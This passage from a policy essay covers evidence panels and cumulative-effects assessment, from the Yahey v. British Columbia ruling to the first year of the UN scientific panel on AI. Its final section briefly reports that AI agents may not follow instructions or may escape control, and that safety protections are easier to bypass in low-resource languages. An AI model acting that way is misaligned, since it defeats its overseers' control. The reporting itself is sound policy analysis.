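| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
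| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry about it | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen person who read the message would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not about 63 times in 100. For support for public action, the figure is between 50 and 51, which is close to chance. The effect could be slightly above zero, but the interval rules out a substantial one. Adding to the message that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

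The consensus message did not provoke a backlash. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. This is evidence against the common fear that stating a consensus only hardens opposition.

The researchers recruited volunteers online. Most were urban, 68 per cent had a degree, and only nine lived in Lebanon. Many already accepted climate change, which left little room for improvement. They read one short message, whereas a panel's findings reach the public repeatedly over many years. Even so, earlier analyses that pooled many studies, most of them American, had found much the same pattern. A reader can learn that nearly all climate scientists agree and still object to a fuel tax, because the objection doesn't depend on what scientists think.

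### Rating other governments

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report on how well other governments fight human trafficking. It places each country in Tier 1 (the best), 2 or 3, and in 2004 it added a watch list between the second and third tiers. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, tested whether countries rated in the report were quicker to make trafficking a crime.

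Their data run from 2000 to 2011, and the main models cover about 160 countries, of which 107 passed a full criminal law in that time. The models estimate the chance that a country without such a law will pass one in a given year. The chance was 3.6 to 3.9 times as high for countries in the report as for countries outside it. It was about 5 times as high for those on the watch list and 7 times as high for those in Tier 3. A country's first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of passing a law in the third year afterward.

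These differences could arise without the report having any influence if Washington tended to rate countries that were about to act anyway. Kelley and Simmons therefore examined how countries came to be included in the report and rated badly. Countries entered sooner when more information was available and when trafficking was worse. Their wealth, their trade with the United States and the American aid they received made no difference. Badly rated countries tended to be more corrupt and to have fewer civil liberties, which should have made a new law less likely. They were also more likely to have ratified the UN's trafficking protocol, which should have made one more likely, so the main models control for ratification. The results held when Kelley and Simmons left out the report's first four years, the European Union, or every country that had stayed in the top or bottom tier throughout.

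Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that none of this proves causation. Until 2009, the department normally rated a country only if it had reliable evidence of at least 100 trafficking cases, and a government that had begun recording cases might already have been preparing a law. Tier 1 countries were also 3.4 times as likely to act as unrated countries, even though the report praised them. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these governments wanted to keep their good standing, but the same pattern would appear if the report tended to cover countries where officials were already paying attention.

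The rater in this case was the world's most powerful government. Since 2004 a bad rating has put American aid at risk, though countries have rarely lost any. The amount of aid by itself had little effect, and rated countries that received none still seemed about twice as likely to act as unrated ones, though the evidence for this is weaker. A panel of scientists would have less power to influence governments. The outcome measured was a change in the law, which may or may not have reduced trafficking.

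From 2001 to 2005, the World Bank published data on business regulation without ranking countries. It then began ranking them by ease of doing business, which allows a test of what ranking adds to publishing data. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that governments cut the time and cost of starting a business after the rankings became public. Indonesia's president ordered that the country rise from 109th place to 40th. More than 50 governments set up or assigned committees that used the Bank's indicators. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13. Governments that already wanted reform were probably the most likely to set up a committee, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the committees.

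Each reform moved countries with a committee up about one place in the ranking, compared with about half a place for countries without one. Committees apparently picked the reforms that counted most towards the score. This shows that a ranking can strongly direct officials' effort and easily misdirect it. Another study, cited by Doshi and colleagues, compared the Bank's scores with what firms reported and found the two largely unrelated, because the index measured rules as written. The Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered figures for China, Saudi Arabia and other countries.

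### Why it matters that a report names somebody

Kelley and Simmons describe three ways a rating can put pressure on a government. Opposition parties and campaigners can use it at home, it may embarrass the minister responsible, and outsiders such as investors may change their plans. Pakistan's Interior Ministry, for instance, announced that leaving the trafficking watch list had improved the country's stature, and credited its own minister. All three pressures depend on knowing which governments have done worse than others.

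A global synthesis gives them much less to work with. The IPCC's 2018 figure for global emission cuts did not show ministers whether their own country was ahead or behind. In the ten-state model, such a finding raises the probability that the harm is real but does not change each state's private gain from acting. A ranking adds to that gain, because a state that acts improves its own position whatever the others do. But to make a state act, the added gain must be at least as large as the penalty a regulator would need to impose. The prospect of a better rank may well persuade a state to pass a new criminal law, but it is less likely to persuade one to close its coal industry.

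Panels whose summaries need governments' approval will find it hard to single anyone out, as the removal of figures for groups of countries from the IPCC's 2014 summary showed. Others can use a panel's evidence to do so, as researchers and campaigners did when they traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China. But rankings are a flawed tool for slow, diffuse risks because the harm depends on the total, while a ranking only compares countries with each other, so some country will rank first even if every country is getting worse.

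### An inference for panels

None of these studies examined an assessment panel. One inference, which goes beyond what their authors claim, is that officials respond to evidence when they can take a cheap, specific step on their own authority. For slow, diffuse risks, there is usually no such step, because no single official controls the total risk and the useful steps are often expensive.

The Brazilian result fits the inference well, since a mayor could order a reminder letter at little cost. But every mayor in the trial heard about the same cheap policy, so nobody knows how they would have responded to an expensive one. The inference is incomplete, because all 73 trials in the American cities tested something cheap and specific that the city could do, and nearly three-quarters still led to no change. An official also needs a routine that can include the change, or a superior who insists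 on creating one.

The climate messages fit the inference only loosely. Participants had no particular action to take, much as players in the threshold games did not know how much effort would be enough. But the message also failed to increase the number who ticked a box in favour of public action, which takes almost no effort, so the burden of acting cannot be the whole explanation. Trafficking laws are a partial exception in the other direction. Many governments passed them even though they take up legislative time and can offend people who profit from cheap labour. Passing a law was a specific step within their power, and the rating may have outweighed these drawbacks.

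A trial on antibiotic prescribing in England suggests that somebody can sometimes create the missing action, even for a risk like resistance. In 2014 England's chief medical officer wrote to general practices whose prescribing was among the highest fifth in their area. The letter told each practice that it prescribed more antibiotics than 80 per cent of its neighbours and suggested simple ways to prescribe fewer. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues randomly chose which of about 1,600 practices would get it first. Over the next six months those practices prescribed 3.3 per cent fewer antibiotics than the others. The reduction is small, and the trial did not measure resistance. But for a national problem, the letter gave each practice a comparison with its neighbours and a step its doctors could take the same day. The comparison was possible only because the health service already counted every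 practice's prescriptions.

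## Cumulative-effects assessment: the method and its record in practice

For most harms that build up from many small acts, nobody keeps a running total like England's count of prescriptions. Cumulative-effects assessment estimates such a total from past, present and foreseeable actions. American agencies had to consider cumulative effects by law for most of the past half-century, and Canadian developers have had to since 1995, so there is a long record of how the requirement works in practice.

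### The tyranny of small decisions

In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep them, since the train was the only reliable way out of town in bad weather. But on ordinary days they drove, flew or took the bus, and the railway lost too much money to continue, though nobody had ever asked residents whether they wanted to lose the service. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn argues more generally that a hundred consumers who each make a choice would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

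The ecologist William Odum (1982) applied this idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes as owners converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. Florida's Everglades declined in the same way, as people added canals, roads and Miami water wells one by one. Odum wanted decision makers to consider whole systems but expected little change, because politicians and scientists are both rewarded for solving small problems.

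Small decisions can add up to a bad result for two reasons, which call for different remedies. People may not see the total, in which case adding it up could be enough. Or they may see it and still gain by carrying on, like the states in the ten-state model, in which case someone has to limit what each of them does.

### The definition and the method

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or permit it, but agencies may still approve a harmful project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations on how to comply. Their definition of cumulative impact, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), covers the effect of the proposed action when added to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable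 future actions", whoever takes them. Under this definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". A highway agency therefore had to count the effects of a shopping centre that others were expected to build, even though the agency could not forbid it.

Agencies struggled with cumulative-effects assessment for two decades before the Council on Environmental Quality published a handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). Its eleven steps can be condensed to six.

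| Step | What the assessor does | Common failing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose valued components | Pick the few things that matter most, such as a fish population or a town's drinking water | Studying everything thinly |
| Set boundaries | Follow the river basin or the herd's range, for as long as the effects last | Stopping at the county line or when the project closes |
| Fix a baseline | Describe the state against which to measure change | Treating a damaged state as normal |
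| Add up the actions | Combine past, present and foreseeable ones | Leaving out other developers' plans |
| Compare with a threshold | Check whether the total exceeds what the component can withstand | Having no threshold |
| Assign follow-up | Monitor the result and name who must respond | Leaving it to nobody |

Effects are hard to add up because they can interact. Two effects can partly cancel out, or they can reinforce each other, as when fertiliser and warm water from a power station together produce an algal bloom that neither would have caused alone. Responsibility is also divided among many bodies. The handbook cites a government review which found that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

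Setting thresholds is the hardest part of cumulative-effects assessment. When scientists cannot say how much a resource can bear, the Council on Environmental Quality advises comparing the total effect with national, regional or local goals. This is sensible, but setting a goal means deciding what people will tolerate, and assessors have no more authority to decide that than a scientific panel does.

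### Forty projects and a wetland

Suppose a region has 1,000 square kilometres of wetland, and ecologists have found that its birds will decline sharply if more than 15 per cent disappears. The permit office treats any loss below 1 per cent as insignificant. Forty developers each apply to drain 5 square kilometres, or 0.5 per cent, and the office approves all forty. Together they drain 200 square kilometres, or 20 per cent, which exceeds the 15 per cent threshold.

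A cumulative assessment would detect this. The thirtieth project brings the loss to the 15 per cent limit, and the thirty-first exceeds it. A good assessor would see the problem sooner by counting foreseeable projects. If 25 projects exist and 15 more are foreseeable, the assessor of the twenty-sixth can report an expected total loss of 20 per cent, although that project would bring the loss to only 13 per cent.

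How to act on the finding is less clear. The government could approve five more projects and then stop, hold all forty to 0.375 per cent each, or make developers restore wetland elsewhere. Each option divides a fixed total among competing users, so it requires authority over all of them. An official who rules on one application at a time lacks that authority, and the developer can truthfully tell that official that 0.5 per cent will hardly make a difference.

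A project with no significant effect of its own can still contribute to a significant cumulative effect, although assessors often reason that it cannot. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) gives the example of a stream whose fish are safe as long as 30 per cent of the water remains. One project wants to take 40 per cent of the water and another 35 per cent. Neither would have a detectable effect alone, but together they would take 75 per cent and devastate the fish. Monitoring the fish after the first project would not reveal the danger, because they would still be healthy.

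### Baselines that move

In the wetland example, every developer measured the loss against the original 1,000 square kilometres. If each project instead drained 0.5 per cent of the remaining wetland, the share left after *n* projects would be 0.995 to the power *n*. Forty projects would remove 18 per cent of the wetland and 139 would remove half, although each project's loss would be well below the 1 per cent threshold.

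People's memories can shift a baseline in much the same way. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline only from there. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea on three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Loren McClenachan measured trophy fish in photographs taken at Key West, Florida, and found that their average weight fell from about 20 kilograms in 1956 to 2.3 in 2007, while tourists kept paying much the same price for the trip.

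Duinker and Greig think assessors should spend little time on the past. They argue that nobody can undo past damage, so the effect of a project is the difference between a future with it and a future without it. This is the right way to measure what one more project adds, but it leaves out earlier losses because both futures start from the present. An absolute threshold, such as a minimum number of caribou, solves most of this problem because it stays the same as people forget how large the herds once were. But someone has to set it before the people who remember larger herds are gone.

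### A single score for the oceans

Benjamin Halpern and colleagues made the best-known attempt to add up unlike pressures in *A global map of human impact on marine ecosystems* (2008). They divided the ocean into squares of one kilometre and gave each a score:

score = sum, over every pressure *i* and ecosystem *j*, of D*ᵢ* × E*ⱼ* × μ*ᵢⱼ*

Here D is the intensity of a pressure, such as fishing or pollution, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is 1 if the ecosystem is present in that square and 0 if not. The weight μ reflects how vulnerable that ecosystem is to that pressure. The weights came from a survey of experts. According to a presentation by Heinemann, a member of the team, the experts considered the pressure's spatial scale and frequency, how much of the ecosystem it disrupts, and the ecosystem's resistance and recovery time.

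Take a square that contains seagrass and rocky reef and faces three pressures. The intensities and weights below are invented.

| Pressure | Seagrass | Rocky reef | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient pollution (0.6) | 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Fishing (0.5) | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Warming (0.4) | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| All three | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 |

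Nutrient pollution contributes most to the score in this square, and a coastal authority may be able to reduce it but can do very little about warming. This breakdown is probably more useful to officials than the score itself.

The 2008 map combined 17 pressures and 20 ecosystems. It showed that human activity affected every part of the ocean and that 41 per cent was strongly affected by several pressures at once. Over the next five years, scores rose across nearly two-thirds of the ocean, mostly because of climate change. *Cumulative impacts to global marine ecosystems projected to more than double* (Halpern, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) used ten pressures and two climate scenarios to project that the total would grow to between 2.2 and 2.6 times its present level by about 2050. Coasts would have the highest scores, but scores would rise faster offshore, especially near the equator. Many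 countries that depend on the sea would see large increases.

The formula adds the pressures together, but real pressures often amplify or offset each other, and ecosystems may change little for a long time and then collapse. A doubled score therefore does not mean twice the damage. The maps are good for seeing where pressures overlap and which ones are growing, but the formula contains no threshold, so a government cannot use them to determine how much pressure is too much.

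### What reviewers found

Early American practice was poor. The Council on Environmental Quality cites a study by Lance McCold and James Holman of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. In a typical year, agencies wrote about 45,000 of these assessments and 450 full impact statements. Small projects therefore received the lightest study, although their effects are the most likely to go unnoticed until they add up.

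Canada has required cumulative assessment since 1995 (Blakley, Noble and MacLean, *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*). In 2006, Duinker and Greig concluded that it was doing more harm than good, because the public might wrongly believe that somebody was protecting the environment as a whole. They blamed the incentives first. The developer pays for the assessment, wants approval at the lowest cost, and has no reason to study what other companies are doing to the same river. Competitors keep their plans confidential. Consultants typically assess the project by itself, then add a short chapter on cumulative effects. Most look only a few years ahead, and hardly anyone has done the long research needed to find a threshold.

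Duinker and Greig based this on two decades of work in the field and did not systematically review cases, though they cite a study of 12 Canadian assessments that found similar weaknesses. Greig (2008), in *Refocusing Cumulative Effects Assessment*, later called performance "hugely disappointing", and Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016), in *Looking up, down and sideways*, still found "practice wanting and progress slow". Duinker or Greig was an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weak evidence of a growing consensus. Blakley's *Trends, issues and insights in cumulative effects assessment*, a more independent review of the international literature, reports that the concept was still poorly understood in 2018.

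These reviewers judged the quality of documents. None compared rivers or forests in places with and without the requirement, so they cannot show that it had no effect. Some developers may have moved a road or shrunk a mine because of it before filing. But chapters without evidence probably did little to protect the environment.

Nearly all the critics recommend regional assessment, in which a government studies a whole river basin or forest once, decides how much development it can bear, and judges each application against that total. The work would then fall to a body that can see every project and has some power over them, rather than to small developers, who do it badly. Duinker and Greig admit that they have no specific ideas about how governments should take this on. They mention a framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area near Toronto, which specialists designed but nobody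 put into effect. Canadian law has provided for federal regional assessments since 2019, and the government has commissioned a few, including one on exploratory oil drilling off Newfoundland. But, as British Columbia discovered, a regional assessment doesn't limit development unless permits depend on it.

### Yahey v. British Columbia

The Blueberry River First Nations live in the north-east of British Columbia, above large deposits of natural gas. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 with the Crown in 1900. The treaty protected their right to hunt, trap and fish, except on land the government might "take up" for settlement, mining, logging and other purposes. The Crown's negotiators also promised no forced interference with their way of life.

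Over the following century the province approved wells, pipelines, roads, logging, farms and dams, one permit at a time. Marvin Yahey, then the community's chief, sued in 2015. Earlier cases about treaty rights had concerned a single permit or regulation. Yahey claimed that all the projects together had broken the treaty, not that any one of them had. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) call this piecemeal infringement in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*.

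The Supreme Court of British Columbia's judgment in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), which is more than 500 pages long, gives an unusually full account of how officials learned of cumulative effects without acting on them. In 2011 the province's Forest Practices Board, an independent watchdog, reported that nobody was required to assess the combined effect of the many minor activities officials kept authorising. Methods for doing so existed, but there was "no one to tell", because no official made decisions about cumulative effects. Rachel Holt, an ecologist who had sat on the board, explained in court that one person authorises a patch of logging and another authorises a well, but neither is responsible for deciding whether the next activity would push the combined effect past an acceptable limit.

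The province's auditor general reached similar conclusions in 2015, finding that the forests ministry lacked clear direction and the powers it needed to manage cumulative effects, and that few thresholds existed. In 2016 the province approved a Cumulative Effects Framework. Under it, officials would assess the condition of four things people valued: forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. By the summer of 2020 they had finished only the grizzly bear assessment, and the forester who set the logging limit for one district found it difficult to use. The framework set no thresholds and created no legal duties, and Justice Emily Burke, who heard the case, described the result as "largely business as usual". The manager in charge told a lawyer that the framework never sets limits on acceptable change and had set none by 2014.

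The most important evidence on the state of the land came from a dataset that the province had helped create. Around 2017, provincial officials and several First Nations needed figures they could all trust, so a contractor merged separate government records of roads, wells, logging and other disturbances into one map. A technician extracted the area that Blueberry claimed, about 40,000 square kilometres, and calculated how much of it lay near a disturbance.

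| Share of the claim area | Within 250 metres of a disturbance | Within 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Blueberry's atlas, 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| Joint dataset, 2018 | 85% | 91% |

Part of the rise is due to extra categories in the joint dataset, such as trails and communities, so the table exaggerates the pace of change. Less than 14 per cent of the claim area was intact forest. Under a federal guideline for caribou, at least 65 per cent of a herd's range should be undisturbed, which gives the herd a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 put disturbance at 79 to 93 per cent in the part of the claim area that one herd used.

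The province's lawyers argued that these figures overstated the damage, that people can still hunt in a clearing, and that the treaty was intact as long as some meaningful rights remained. They had a point about the map, since land within 250 metres of a road may still be usable. But Burke noted that the province used the same data to manage the land and that its own witnesses called the data the best available. She also heard community members describe having to travel further for fewer animals. She held that it was enough that development had "significantly and meaningfully diminished" their ability to live by hunting, fishing and trapping, and concluded that "the tipping point has been reached".

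Burke made four declarations on 29 June 2021. The first was that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative effects, and that its weak methods of assessing them had contributed to the breach. The second was that it had taken up so much land that too little remained for the community to exercise its rights. The third was that it could no longer authorise activities that breached the treaty or unjustifiably infringed those rights. The fourth was that both sides had to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. Burke suspended the third declaration for six months to allow time for talks.

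The province did not appeal. In January 2023 it signed an agreement with Blueberry that reopens the claim area to development but limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year. The agreement also reduces logging and sets up a C$200 million restoration fund. The Forest Practices Board had issued its warning twelve years earlier, and the reports in between had not produced a cap on total disturbance.

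The assessments did matter in the end because, as in the Urgenda case, a government found it hard to dispute findings that its own representatives had helped to produce. Burke also did not need attribution in the climate scientists' sense. The same government had authorised all the activities, so she did not have to work out how much harm each had caused. But the case would be difficult to repeat for most diffuse risks. Blueberry had a constitutionally protected treaty, a defined territory and a single defendant, whereas people harmed by antibiotic resistance have none of these.

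### The European "in combination" test

Under Article 6(3) of the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992, authorities must assess any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, alone or "in combination" with others. They may approve it only if they are sure that it will not harm the site's integrity. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means no reasonable scientific doubt may remain. Governments can still approve a plan or project after a negative finding for reasons of overriding public interest, but only if there is no alternative and they compensate for the damage.

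Dutch nitrogen policy shows how strong this can be. Ammonia from livestock and fumes from traffic and industry had pushed nitrogen on many protected heaths and dunes above the level the plants can withstand. From 2015 the Dutch government let farms and builders add a little more because it expected reductions later. It also exempted the smallest contributions from permits, a version of the 1 per cent test. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities could not count on benefits that were still uncertain. In May 2019 the Netherlands' highest administrative court struck down the scheme, which halted or delayed about 18,000 projects.

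The Dutch government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour and offered to buy out farmers. Farmers blocked roads in protest and helped a new party win the 2023 provincial elections. Nitrogen levels are still too high at many sites. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half the vulnerable area below the harmful level by the end of 2030.

The test therefore keeps small contributions from being overlooked, which few American or Canadian assessments have managed. But it acts abruptly, because a permit rule can block the next project but cannot by itself reduce emissions from existing farms. It also protects only designated sites, which cover just under a fifth of the EU's land.

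### The American retreat

The United States wrote the most widely copied definition of cumulative impact but has dropped it twice. The first Trump administration removed it in 2020, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) states that cumulative impact, as defined in 1978, "is repealed". The Biden administration restored the concept in 2022. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw all its regulations under the Act, effective that April, and it finalized the withdrawal in January 2026. Federal agencies now follow their own procedures, many of which no longer require a separate analysis of cumulative effects.

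In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court found that the board's impact statement, though about 3,600 pages long, contained too little about the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining that would follow. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, particularly ones it does not regulate, and that courts should generally defer to agencies on how much to include.

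Kavanaugh's complaint about delay is fair, since even a study of that length did not spare the railway years of litigation. It is also reasonable to ask what an agency should do with a finding about oil wells it cannot forbid. But the reasoning is awkward for diffuse harms, because hardly any agency regulates more than a small part of the total, and if each may leave out what the others control, none has to assess the combined harm.

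The Act remains in force, and since 2023 it has expressly required agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of what they approve. Agencies can still choose to study cumulative effects, and some states have their own requirements. California's transport department notes in its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* that the federal regulations no longer exist, but it has kept the guidance online because parts of it remain useful for assessments under the state's environmental law.

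## The first year of the UN scientific panel on AI

Environmental law gives somebody the job of adding up small effects, though they often do it badly. The nearest equivalent for AI is a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. By early December, the panel had published a preliminary report and two briefs.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In December 2018 the governments of Canada and France announced an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. The United States was the only G7 country to stay out. Its officials feared that the panel would burden companies and repeat work the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was already doing. By the time the United States joined in 2020, the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, which ran projects through working groups instead of assessing research.

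Interest revived in 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government. That July, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One was a commission that would build expert agreement about the opportunities and risks of the most capable models. Ho and colleagues warned that the commission would have little settled research to review and that politics could distort its work.

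Sceptics also doubted that the IPCC was a good model. Climate scientists share well-tested physics and long public temperature records, while AI researchers have no comparable theory and companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves. A report on AI that took five years to write would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues tried to meet these objections in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They doubted that one body could do everything, so they recommended both a UN process and a smaller group of scientists. The UN could include every country but would probably be slow and political. The smaller group could report quickly on the risks of advanced AI but would have less standing in countries it left out.

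A smaller group, which writes the International AI Safety Report, predates the UN panel. Governments commissioned the report in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. About 100 experts wrote each of the two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. Some 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate advisers, but the writers have the final say over the text. The report covers only general-purpose AI and sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. At a session on the second edition, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio highlighted the rapid rise of AI agents, systems that can work for long periods without supervision.

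### What the General Assembly set up

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body wanted a group of scientists modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). World leaders accepted the idea in September 2024. The General Assembly adopted detailed terms on 26 August 2025, by consensus, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

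Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must publish one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report a year and can add briefs on particular topics. They synthesise and analyse existing research but have no mandate to produce their own.

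The panel is not allowed to address military uses of AI, so it cannot study how replacing soldiers with machines affects citizens' influence over the state.

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. UN staff must support it within existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions.

Each year the panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss AI. The Dialogue cannot make rules, and its main product is a summary by its two co-chairs. After the second Dialogue, in May 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the UN's digital policy during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether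 the panel and the Dialogue continue.

| | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report or cycle | One year | Six to seven years |
| Who chooses the topics | The panel | Governments agree the outlines |
| Authors | 40 members | Hundreds of scientists in each cycle |
| Review of drafts | No procedure laid down in advance | Experts and governments comment in several rounds |
| Government approval | None | Line by line for summaries |
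| Who writes the procedures | The panel's own leaders | Member governments |
| Who receives the report | A Dialogue that cannot make rules | Treaty members, who write their own climate plans |

Governments argued over how much control to keep over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise, in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes.

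Under the final design, no government can delay the report or remove a figure from it, whereas the IPCC's members still cannot agree when their next reports should appear. But the design also means that no government has accepted the findings, so a government that dislikes them can reply that it never agreed to them. Dutch judges could rely on IPCC figures partly because the Dutch government did not dispute them. The AI panel's members also know that governments will decide whether the panel survives, which gives them some reason not to offend anyone.

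### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and on 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, as a core issue. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre.

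The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. The previous September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel, however, will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy (UN News, 2026). Two of its members are American scientists, though they do not represent their government.

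The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel could lead to. The IPCC's first report helped start negotiations on a climate treaty, and a government that wants no AI treaty has reason to oppose a first step toward one. But without a UN panel, other governments would still read reports on AI, and Washington would have even less influence over who wrote them.

### What the panel has published

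The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, and released their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) draws on nearly 400 sources and covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and governance. The members describe it as a broad consensus that none of them has to endorse in every detail.

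They warn mainly that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. They cite a study in which the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months, and they report that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use it. The IPCC faced a similar difficulty in 1990, when it could not yet separate human-caused warming from natural variability, but AI is changing much faster than the climate did.

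Parts of the report show signs of haste. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the later chapter gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. The error is trivial, but an outside reviewer could easily have caught it, and the panel says wider consultation with outside experts is still to come. It plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

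In September, after a security incident that summer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on how people could lose control of AI agents. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief.

The second brief, in November, was about capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems). In health and agriculture, systems designed for one task have already brought documented benefits. But many AI systems work much worse in languages with little training data, and in some of these languages users can get around safety protections more easily. The panel therefore sees value in tests that countries develop with native speakers.

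Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) also reports the panel's view that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow systems or adapting open models. This is plausible for risks that come from depending on a foreign supplier, but much less so for diffuse ones. A country with its own system for spotting crop disease would still be exposed to the effects of other countries' systems on world labour markets or on the news its citizens read online.

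### Sudden and gradual harm

The *Preliminary Report* has eight main findings. Some concern sudden harm, such as a cyberattack or an agent that escapes control, and others concern changes that build up over years. Several cover both, so sorting them takes some judgement.

| Main finding | Kind of harm it mostly concerns |
|---|---|
| Capabilities are outpacing measurement and governance | Sudden |
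| Only a few companies and countries have trained frontier models | Gradual |
| AI's inputs and outcomes are uneven across countries and languages | Gradual |
| Many countries have little influence over how AI develops | Gradual |
| AI needs skills, data and institutions to be useful | Neither |
| Agents require a different kind of governance | Sudden |
| AI can erode people's shared sense of reality | Gradual |
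| AI is changing human rights, including children's | Both |

By this count, the report gives more attention to gradual harm than to sudden harm. A week after the report came out, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that it gave prominence to catastrophic risk and treated the distributed harms of existing systems much more thinly. This criticism is wrong about the number of findings but closer to the truth about the evidence behind them.

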